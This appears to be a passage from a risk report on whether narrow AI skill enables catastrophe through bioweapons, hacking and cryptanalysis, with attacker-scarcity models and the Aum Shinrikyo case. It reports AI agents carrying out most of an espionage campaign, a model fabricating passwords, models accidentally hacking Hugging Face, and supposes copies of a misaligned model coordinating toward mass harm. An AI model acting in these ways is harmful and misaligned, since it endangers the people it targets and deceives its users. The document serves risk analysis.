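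### Developers' assessments

Anthropic's safety policy similarly distinguishes help with known weapons from help with new ones. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic does not think the model can do the same for new weapons, because the model's weaknesses limit how well it can replace scarce experts. The company released the model with extra safeguards for biology.

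Some of the evidence comes from planning exercises. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon (Future of Life Institute, *Human uplift trials*, 2025). One group had the internet, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without AI.

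Anthropic ran further exercises with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Section 2* of an online summary of the company's assessment reports that participants' plans in a virology exercise contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with an earlier model. The summary's *CB Threat Models* section reports that no participant in a broader exercise produced a plan that graders considered both workable and heavily dependent on the AI's help. The model's failures were in expert judgement rather than factual knowledge. It tended to make plans too complicated and couldn't reliably tell feasible ideas from unfeasible ones.

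Some users already have that judgement. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and objects that the company acted voluntarily, without legal safeguards to back it up. Work that could support a weapon may have another purpose, so the cases don't prove that anyone was building one. Opinion is also divided on the overall danger, and MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) notes that quite a few scientists think existing protections are sufficient.

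### Whether narrow skill suffices

Nothing in this evidence suggests that AI needs goals of its own to contribute to a biological catastrophe. The case that narrow skill is enough is weaker. The design tools are narrow, but professional chemists and biologists ran them, chose what to look for and, in the bacteriophage work, built the results. A novice would gain more from a chat model, which is useful as an adviser because it can explain, plan and troubleshoot across many subjects.

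The two kinds of system are also merging. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether general AI agents can operate biology software, design DNA and write instructions for laboratory robots. The agents matched or exceeded human experts. Such an agent could do some of the specialist work now needed to run design tools, and automated equipment could reduce the need for manual skill.

How much AI adds depends largely on who the attacker is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone attackers gain mostly information, while organised groups can pool their skills and turn information into practical ability. Insiders can bypass controls that would stop an outsider. States gain least in relative terms, but a small improvement to a capable programme could matter more than a large improvement to an incompetent one. Trials with novices provide little evidence about these differences, and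 METR's commentary notes that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run. These comparisons also leave open how many capable people would want to attack.

It is reasonable to claim that narrow skill is enough for harm below the scale of a catastrophe, provided that trained people supply the rest. Killing millions would probably require a contagious disease that defeated existing medicine and public health. A design tool could in principle give a skilled team the one thing it lacked, but the closest demonstration so far is the bacteriophage work, which produced viruses that can't infect people. Extinction would be harder still to cause, for the reasons Vermeer's RAND team gave, and none of these experiments bears on whether a designed disease could cause it.

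## Hacking and code-breaking: agents that are skilled in one field

Hacking systems are much more like agents than the biology tools are, because an AI that plans an attack on a computer can also carry it out, whereas an AI that designs a virus needs people with a laboratory to make it. Hacking systems can work through an attack over many steps and change course when something fails. But they do this within one field, and usually toward a goal that a person gave them.

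### From a flaw to a break-in

An attacker first has to find a flaw in software, such as a mistake in how a program handles memory. The attacker then has to develop an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never allowed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding flaws and developing exploits as separate skills, because a model can improve at one without improving much at the other. Once inside a network, the attacker has to work out which machines matter, gain access to them, avoid detection, and steal or damage something.

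Autonomy matters least for work that needs doing only once. A flaw in a popular program exists in every copy, so one discovery can expose millions of machines, whether a person or an AI made it. The work inside a network is different for each victim, and human hackers have to repeat it every time. If AI does a fraction *a* of the labour in each attack, the same group of people can attack

1 / (1 − a)

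times as many victims. AI that does half the work doubles the number, while AI that does 90 percent multiplies it by ten and AI that does 99 percent by a hundred. The last few steps that still need a person therefore limit the harm far more than their share of the work suggests. The formula assumes that AI succeeds as often as people do and that people's time is the only limit.

### How large a jump Mythos Preview was

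Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so they could secure their own software, along with up to $100 million in credits for the work.

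Because some critics suspected hype, Epoch AI combined public results from about 15 hacking tests, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In some earlier comparisons the two models had scored about the same, partly because the testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several tests.

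The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge in spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in finding flaws are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, both of which save people time.

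The model also improved at operating inside networks. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant progress on simulated multi-step attacks. One simulation, Cooling Tower, involves an industrial control system. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. Quinn notes that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

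Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model, so none of this required a specialised hacking system. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz thought its hacking skill had become quite scary but its other abilities probably had not. The sceptic Gary Marcus considers the question of whether the model is AGI a red herring, and writes in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that AI "doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm". Both judgements fit the narrow-skill claim, although the dangerous skill came as part of a broad system.

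Other companies soon faced the same decision. On 1 September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company planned a broad release but at first limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 many people expected AI-assisted hackers to break into websites on a huge scale. About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP, and on 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

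The developers had known about one of the flaws since a 2024 audit. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, explains that they knew of no way to use it to take over a server, and feared that a fix would break other software. Work on the fix stalled repeatedly. In August 2026, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help find a way to exploit PHP. A Google team found the flaws independently some weeks later.

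According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, Calif used only generally available models and no special tools. Calif said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. The episode is therefore stronger evidence of what AI can do for experts than of what it can do alone.

The plan was to keep the flaws secret until the largest web hosts had installed the fix. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), details began to leak the day before the release, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit at work. European and British agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. Companies and governments shut down hundreds of websites, and Japanese banks went offline.

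The mass break-in did not happen. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against one researcher's decoy servers, which he had deliberately made easy to exploit. One security company withdrew its statement that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

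*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a hacking campaign that the security firm Dream attributes to a Chinese group. The attackers identified about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed the list to 240 in four countries, and broke into 24. They only left themselves a way back into 22 of these and concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation linked to the US government. They had to tailor their exploit to that make of firewall and combine it with another flaw to gain full control.

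Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, attributes the lack of a disaster to the coordinated release and to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. We can't tell from the lack of a disaster alone, because the early fixes and shutdowns may have prevented one. The flaws also may not stay hard to exploit. According to SC Media UK, the security firm Trail of Bits says it has built, but not released, an exploit that works on servers with normal settings.

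### Attacks that AI largely carries out

Anthropic's threat reports from 2025 describe attacks in which AI did much more than advise. In August the company reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it reported an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. Only a few break-ins succeeded. The model sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

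By the formula above, 80 to 90 percent automation would let a group attack five to ten times as many victims, though the need to check for invented results would reduce that gain. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data, so the campaign combined human goals with an AI agent skilled in one field. Fox points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 International AI Safety Report treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical, but the 2026 report cited semi-autonomous attacks by states.

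Outsiders often have trouble telling how much AI contributed to an attack. Dream found that the firewall attackers had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. These traces show that the attackers had AI help, but not how much of the work it did.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models "inadvertently hacked" Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apparently nobody intended an attack, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent it. An agent with hacking skill can therefore do harm without a hostile user. This gives some support to those who worry about agency, although an accidental break-in is very different from an AI seeking power.

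### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group. Binance said the attackers had used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the AI tool helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets.

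Much of this method was familiar. Stone (2026), in *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance*, notes that TraderTraitor usually gets in by posing as a recruiter and sending a coding test or an app that installs malicious software. The AI tool was the less familiar part of the attack, and it belonged to Binance, not to the attackers.

Binance's account of the theft shows a different way for AI to make hacking worse. When a company gives an internal AI tool wide access to its systems, anyone who takes over the tool gets that access too, without needing an advanced model of their own. The account doesn't establish whether the theft would have failed without the tool.

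### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates with mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve without a secret key. Someone who finds a much faster way to solve one of these problems can weaken every system that relies on it, without having to find a flaw in any particular program.

In 2026 AI models found several such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two that its researchers found with Mythos Preview in July. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The other applied to AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, in a reduced version that scrambles data fewer times.

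At the end of November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on mathematics that underlies the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical.

The most serious finding came on 5 December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government, and they are withholding their methods.

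| Announced in 2026 | What the finding weakens | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | HAWK, a proposed signature scheme | Systems now in use |
| 28 July | A reduced version of AES | Full AES |
| 30 November | Some mathematics behind post-quantum standards, if someone builds a large quantum computer | The standards themselves, and today's encryption |
| 5 December | Some cryptography now in use, which the companies have not named | The US post-quantum standards |

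Nobody has said publicly whether the December findings break any system outright. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the findings might only weaken some mathematical assumptions. OpenAI and Anthropic say there is no immediate threat to the public.

Outsiders cannot check the December findings because the public has neither the code nor a proof. Cryptographer Matthew Green's blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that anyone can confirm a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the secret key. The HAWK attack passed this kind of test on a weaker version of the scheme. For a subtler improvement, such as the one against reduced AES, experts have to check exactly what the proof establishes.

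The consequences still reached far beyond the laboratories. Bitcoin's price plunged during a week of rumours and warnings, and the US National Security Agency called for the move to post-quantum standards to speed up immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The models did mathematics for researchers who wanted to find weaknesses before an enemy did. None of the models had a hostile goal or had to break into anything. The danger is that a government or criminal group could steal the results, or find them independently, and use them. Two companies made their discoveries separately, so a third might well do the same. Switching to new standards would stop future attacks but would not protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded and could decrypt later.

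Green said in July that there could hardly be a better moment for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its old algorithms and can test the new ones before relying on them (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptography depends on.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets. The companies also saw an opportunity, which they called the "defenders' window", to use AI to fix weaknesses that had built up over years.

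Defenders have advantages in software. They can search their own code before they release it, and one repair can protect every user who installs it. The curl result suggests that repeated AI audits can uncover most of the flaws that current models can find. A stronger model might find more, but defenders who get it first can run it before attackers do. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders that early access.

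The advantage depends on how quickly people install repairs. A published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI can shorten the time they need to exploit it. Suppose owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines every ten days. After *t* days, the share still vulnerable is

0.5^(t/10).

If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, 12.5 percent of the machines are still vulnerable when they finish. If AI cuts this to three days, 81 percent are still vulnerable. Defenders with the same AI can write patches faster, but a hospital must still be willing to shut down a machine to install the patch.

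The PHP case shows both effects. The maintainers shared the repair with the largest hosts before the public release, which probably prevented many break-ins. Amazon still saw some exploitation before the release, and Whittaker thinks this suggests that a few highly skilled attackers had a head start. The repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, and many smaller sites remained vulnerable after its release. Whittaker adds that reports of flaws in PHP are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. Some old devices will never get a repair because their manufacturers no longer support them.

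Defenders with equal skill can therefore nearly cancel the attackers' gain at a well-run technology company, but not at an organisation with old equipment and few security staff. Restricted releases also delay attackers for only a limited time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, remained very capable at hacking even after Moonshot removed security material from its training.

### Whether hacking could kill millions

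None of the attacks in 2026 came close to a catastrophe. The Binance theft was less than 1 percent of the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and the company says it replaced nearly all of the money. To cause a catastrophe by hacking, attackers would have to do lasting damage to something people need to stay alive, or gain control of existing weapons.

Finance is the least likely route to mass death. Governments can close markets, suspend payments and restore records from backups. An attack that also corrupted the backups, or a sudden break in the cryptography that banks share, would be much worse, because nobody could be sure who owned what. That could cause economic collapse, but people would have time to organise food and fuel by other means.

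Attacks on power and water systems are more dangerous. A blackout of a few days kills some people, and one that lasted months across a continent could kill a great many. To cause such a long blackout, attackers would have to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, since engineers can reinstall software much sooner. Stuxnet proved that a program can damage machines, but preparing it for a single type of plant took years. An AI agent that could learn each plant's layout by itself would remove much of that labour. Mythos Preview's results on Cooling Tower, a simulation, are an early sign of the relevant skill, but they don't prove that the model would succeed against a real, defended grid.

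Weapons offer the shortest path to millions of deaths, because the destructive power already exists. Luuk's point about weak barriers applies here, since an attacker who got past the authorisation for a launch would need little else. Nuclear states try to prevent this by isolating their command systems and requiring people to confirm an order. An attacker may find it easier to deceive those people than to replace them, for instance by feeding false data into a warning system or cutting communications during a crisis. The leaders would then decide to launch, and the AI would need no aim beyond getting into a network.

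A state that wanted such a disaster could supply the goal and the intelligence on its targets, so an otherwise obedient AI might need only hacking skill to cause a catastrophe. Extinction is much less plausible. Blackouts and theft don't provide a way to find and kill survivors, and even a war with every existing warhead would probably leave some people alive, as Vermeer's team found. Permanent control of the world would also take more than hacking, because people could disconnect machines and rebuild networks unless someone used force to stop them.

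## Whether a shortage of capable attackers limits the danger

People often argue, in reply to worries about misuse, that hardly anyone would cause mass death even if they could, and that most of the few who would are not competent enough. If they are right, the shortage of capable attackers limits the danger from AI that only does what people direct, however skilled the AI becomes.

As a formula, the expected number of successful attacks in a year is

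M × a × t × s,

where M is the number of people with the motive, a is the share of them who are able to carry out an attack, t is the chance that an able person tries in a given year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Because the terms multiply, one very small term keeps the whole product small. But a tenfold rise in any term also makes the product ten times larger, and AI could raise the share who are able.

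### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 people in the world want to cause mass death and 1 percent of them are able to. Each able person has a 1 percent chance of trying each year, and 10 percent of attempts succeed. These invented numbers give 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. If AI gave the ability to one in ten of the people who lacked it and changed nothing else, the able share would rise to 10.9 percent, and there would be a successful attack about every nine years on average.

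The result also depends on whether people with the motive are more or less capable than everyone else. The table keeps the other numbers fixed.

| Link between motive and ability | Able share before AI | Able share with AI | Attacks a year before AI | Attacks a year with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative: would-be killers are less able than most | 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.001 | 0.101 | 101 times |
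| None | 1% | 10.9% | 0.01 | 0.109 | 11 times |
| Positive: would-be killers are more able than most | 10% | 19% | 0.1 | 0.19 | 1.9 times |

People who make the scarcity argument usually have in mind a negative link between skill and the intent to cause harm. Before AI arrives, this link makes the world ten times safer than it would be with no link, but afterwards it makes the world barely safer, because the protection came from attackers' incompetence and AI has removed much of it.

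This assumes that AI helps incompetent people as readily as anyone else. People who plan badly may also use AI badly, and novices in the largest laboratory trial gained little from it. If only one in 100 people who lacked the ability gained it from AI, the rate in the first row would rise to 0.011 attacks a year, which is about the rate without AI if there were no link.

AI that raised attackers' ability could also raise the number of attempts. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, points out that someone who expects a year of work and a 1 percent chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20 percent chance.

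### How many steps an attack takes

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a chain of N steps, all of which an attacker has to pass. If an attacker with power x has a chance p(x) of passing each step, the chance of completing the chain is

p(x)^N.

They assume that p rises with power along an S-shaped curve and that power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

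For example, suppose a million weak actors each have a 10 percent chance of completing each step of an attack, and ten strong actors each have a 90 percent chance. If they all attempt a six-step attack, about one weak actor and five strong ones will succeed. With five steps, about ten weak actors and six strong ones will succeed, and with three steps, about 1,000 weak actors and seven strong ones.

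Sandberg and Nelson conclude that if an attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But weak actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of required steps falls. An AI system that handled some of the steps for its user would in effect reduce that number, so it would add most to the danger from the weakest attackers, who are also the most numerous.

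One very hard step could prevent this. Montague (2023) notes that Sandberg and Nelson accepted that their conclusion might fail if one step were much harder than the others. Helping people with the easy steps makes little difference if almost all of them fail at the hard one. One such step may be predicting whether a virus would cause an epidemic. According to Righetti, nobody can reliably predict this from animal studies, and an attacker who ran extensive tests would probably attract attention.

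### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a group that had the motive, money and staff for a biological attack. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later decided that the cult should bring it about. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at PhD level, and another senior member was a doctor. Righetti puts the cult's spending on weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million, adjusted for inflation.

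The cult's biological programme failed completely. In 1990 members sprayed large amounts of what they hoped was botulinum toxin near Japan's parliament, an airport and two American naval bases, and apparently nobody fell ill. In 1993 they tried anthrax, but they used a vaccine strain and again seem to have harmed no one. The cult then relied on chemical weapons. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

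Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the research behind CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), which drew on interviews with cult members. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he explained the difference by saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a suitably trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe.

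The case shows that motive and money are not enough, and better advice might not have been enough either. Bleek thinks the cult failed as much because of its own bungling as because the task was difficult, and that a later group might be less inept. An AI adviser could have corrected some of the mistakes, but the cult might have ignored the advice. It sprayed its supposed toxin even though tests on mice had shown no effect.

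Aum also shows that people can miss an obvious warning. Neighbours complained about a foul smell during the anthrax attempt, and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The cult also kept trying after repeated failures, so a failed attempt doesn't mean that the attacker has given up.

The other large case is the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001. Swiss researchers who took part in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* named it as the only large-scale misuse of research in their field, and most rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. The main suspect was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher. If he was guilty, the attacker already had rare skills and would have had little need for an adviser.

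### How many people have the motive

Righetti tries to estimate each term for attacks by one to five people not working for a terrorist organisation or a state. For the motive, he starts from a database of 13 people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024. He judges that about two comparable attackers in 30 years might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. He also compares the motive with rare crimes such as attempts to assassinate a US president.

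The public record may miss many cases, since police don't have to report plots they stop early. About eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

The table shows his central estimates. In the AI scenario, AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory, and helps with planning.

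| Group | People who could afford to try | Able to make the virus, before AI | Able to make it, with AI | Attempts a year per million able people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03, rising to 0.06 with AI |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01, rising to 0.02 with AI |

After allowing for practical obstacles and police, Righetti estimates that the number of able people rises 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 percent to 1.05 percent, because most of the newly able people belong to groups with a weaker motive. He also assumes that AI doubles the rate of attempts in those groups. Without that assumption, his rounded figures imply a roughly fivefold rise.

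He therefore assumes that people with more ability are more likely to have a motive, while those who make the scarcity argument usually assume the opposite. He thinks so because trained biologists are more aware of the option and more likely to expect success. If he is right, the world is already less safe than the scarcity argument implies, but AI makes a smaller relative difference.

An "epidemic" in this model kills more than 10,000 people, and Righetti's central estimate for one is 2.5 million deaths. Righetti puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.15 percent before AI and 1.05 percent with it, which over 30 years comes to about 4 percent and 27 percent respectively. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) gave somewhat lower yearly estimates of 0.1 percent before AI and 0.6 percent with it. All these figures are very uncertain. Righetti's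 90 percent range for the yearly chance with AI runs from 0.15 percent to nearly 13 percent.

Impatience also limits the danger. Righetti estimates that of the people who would spend a month on such a project, about a third would spend three months and only 8 percent would spend a year. Forecasts he collected imply that most successes among science graduates would come from the few who kept going for at least a year. To raise the success rate much, AI would have to speed up the work enough that people who would otherwise give up after three to six months could finish it.

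### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives could include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and that no threat of punishment would deter them. Among 8 billion people, that would be more than 8,000.

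The danger from such a small group depends on how destructive each member can be. Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that scenario, no single person could destroy civilization, but hundreds might each destroy a city. He then imagines a biological weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions from a single release. One such group would be enough to destroy civilization, and he thinks civilization would probably not last more than a few years.

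Bostrom also argues that shrinking the residual would reduce the danger surprisingly little, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. It could be one, 1,000 or a million. Suppose each tenfold range from one up to some maximum K is equally likely. With R people in the residual, the chance that there are enough of them is

log R / log K.

Halving R then lowers the risk by a fraction log 2 / log R. That is 10 percent if the residual has 1,000 members and 5 percent if it has a million, which matches the 5 to 10 percent that Bostrom suggests.

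This directly challenges the scarcity argument, but it applies to a technology that already makes mass killing easy for an average person. Where an attack is hard and most attempts fail, the formula M × a × t × s is a better guide, and halving the number of motivated people halves the expected number of attacks. Ćirković, an astronomer, therefore recommends deradicalisation as one response to Bostrom's hypothesis.

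Bostrom doesn't claim that such a technology exists, and he regards the hypothesis as an open question. His threshold for devastation is higher than this report's threshold for catastrophe. At least 15 percent of the world's population must die, or the world's economic output must fall by more than half for over a decade.

### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey on the subject, conducted by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The answers cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

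The median expert gave these probabilities:

- 0.3 percent as a baseline;
- 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test;
- 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus;
- 0.4 percent in that last case if governments and companies also adopted strong safeguards.

The safeguards were a requirement to keep the leading models closed, protection against tricks that bypass a model's refusals, and a requirement that companies that make DNA check their customers and orders.

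Most of the experts surveyed expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the yearly risk was now five times the baseline.

Later forecasts suggest that this reading is too alarming. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, defined by either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was still 0.3 percent, although o3 had passed the test months before. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent. Sixty-five forecasters answered again after learning that novices in the Active Site trial had gained no clear benefit from AI. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate,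 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent.

The median forecast would rise to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of novices with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 5 percent of those without it. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double the forecast risk. Consistent with the scarcity argument, these forecasters evidently think that ability is one limit among several. But they don't think scarcity makes the danger negligible, since even 0.2 percent a year is a 2 percent chance per decade of an outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does comparable economic damage.

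### Accomplices, leaks and safeguards

AI could reduce an attacker's need for accomplices, who may object or go to the police, just as it could for someone planning a coup. NTI's *Risky Business* predicts that automated laboratories will remove the need for years of hands-on training and perhaps, within a decade, run AI-driven research with no human involved. It warns that developers will then have to build safeguards into these systems, because there may be no colleague to notice harmful work.

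Evidence that Righetti collected suggests that attackers with accomplices are caught sooner. In one study, American terrorist groups lasted an average of 370 days between their first preparations and an arrest, while lone attackers lasted about 1,900 days. AI might give lone attackers some of a group's competence while letting them keep the secrecy of acting alone. The comparison may exaggerate this advantage, though, since loners may do little that is illegal for most of that time.

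Lone attackers also often reveal their intentions. Estimates of the share who reveal specific plans range from 21 to 26 percent, and another study found that 76 percent gave at least some hint. If an attacker uses a chatbot, the company running it might also discover the plan if it watches for misuse, but downloading an open model avoids that check. The safeguards that the experts rated highly included keeping the leading models closed, so they offer less protection now that strong open models are only a few months behind the closed ones. Checks by DNA companies would still work, because they don't depend on which model the customer used.

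Sources also disagree about why attacks have been so rare. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes this mostly to technical difficulty, and says that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* replies that AI makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier too, so someone who wants to do harm has little new reason to choose biology. It adds that this could change if economic upheaval created more angry people or if robots reduced the skill required.

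Aum's history supports both views. The group wanted an apocalypse, but when biological weapons proved too hard to make, it switched to a weapon that killed far fewer people than an epidemic could. AI that made biological weapons as easy to make as the alternatives would matter most for attackers like Aum, who want to kill as many people as possible, and much less for terrorists who want publicity or revenge on a particular enemy.

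Better policing could compensate for wider access. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts the police to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 percent of the world's income. Martin warns that even surveillance needed to stop rogue attackers could expand into permanent repression.

The scarcity argument also applies to only part of human misuse. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that the field concentrates on lone attackers and neglects states and terrorist groups. The argument is weak when applied to governments, which have capable staff and may have a motive.

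### Why the limit doesn't apply to an AI agent

Few people want to cause mass death, because most find it abhorrent. An AI agent could cause it without wanting to. Häggström's paperclip maximiser, for example, would kill people as a side effect of making paperclips. The rarity of murderous motives among humans is therefore not evidence about how likely an AI agent is to kill people this way.

Copying also changes how many attackers there are likely to be. Suppose a million people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of having a murderous motive. The chance that at least one of them has it is about 63 percent, but more than a handful almost never will. Now suppose a developer runs a million copies of one model, and training had a one-in-a-million chance of giving that model a murderous goal. The chance that any copy has the goal is only one in a million, but if one has it, they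 all do. The copies could then supply one another with skills and labour, without having to recruit reluctant accomplices.

This can make AI agents either safer or more dangerous than people. If training reliably produces harmless goals, M is zero, which no police force can achieve with humans. If it doesn't, M may equal the number of copies in use. From history we have a rough idea of how many people want to cause a catastrophe, but we have no comparable record for AI agents, so any estimate of M for them has to rest on arguments like Carlsmith's and on tests of the models.

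## How sceptics of AI agents treat misuse

Many AI researchers doubt that language models will ever become agents of the kind Carlsmith describes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called such models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it a fallacy to treat progress on narrow tasks as a step towards general intelligence. Narrow skills could still be dangerous on either view. If Mitchell is right, an AI could become far better than people at hacking without getting any closer to general intelligence, which is the kind of system the narrow-skill claim is about.

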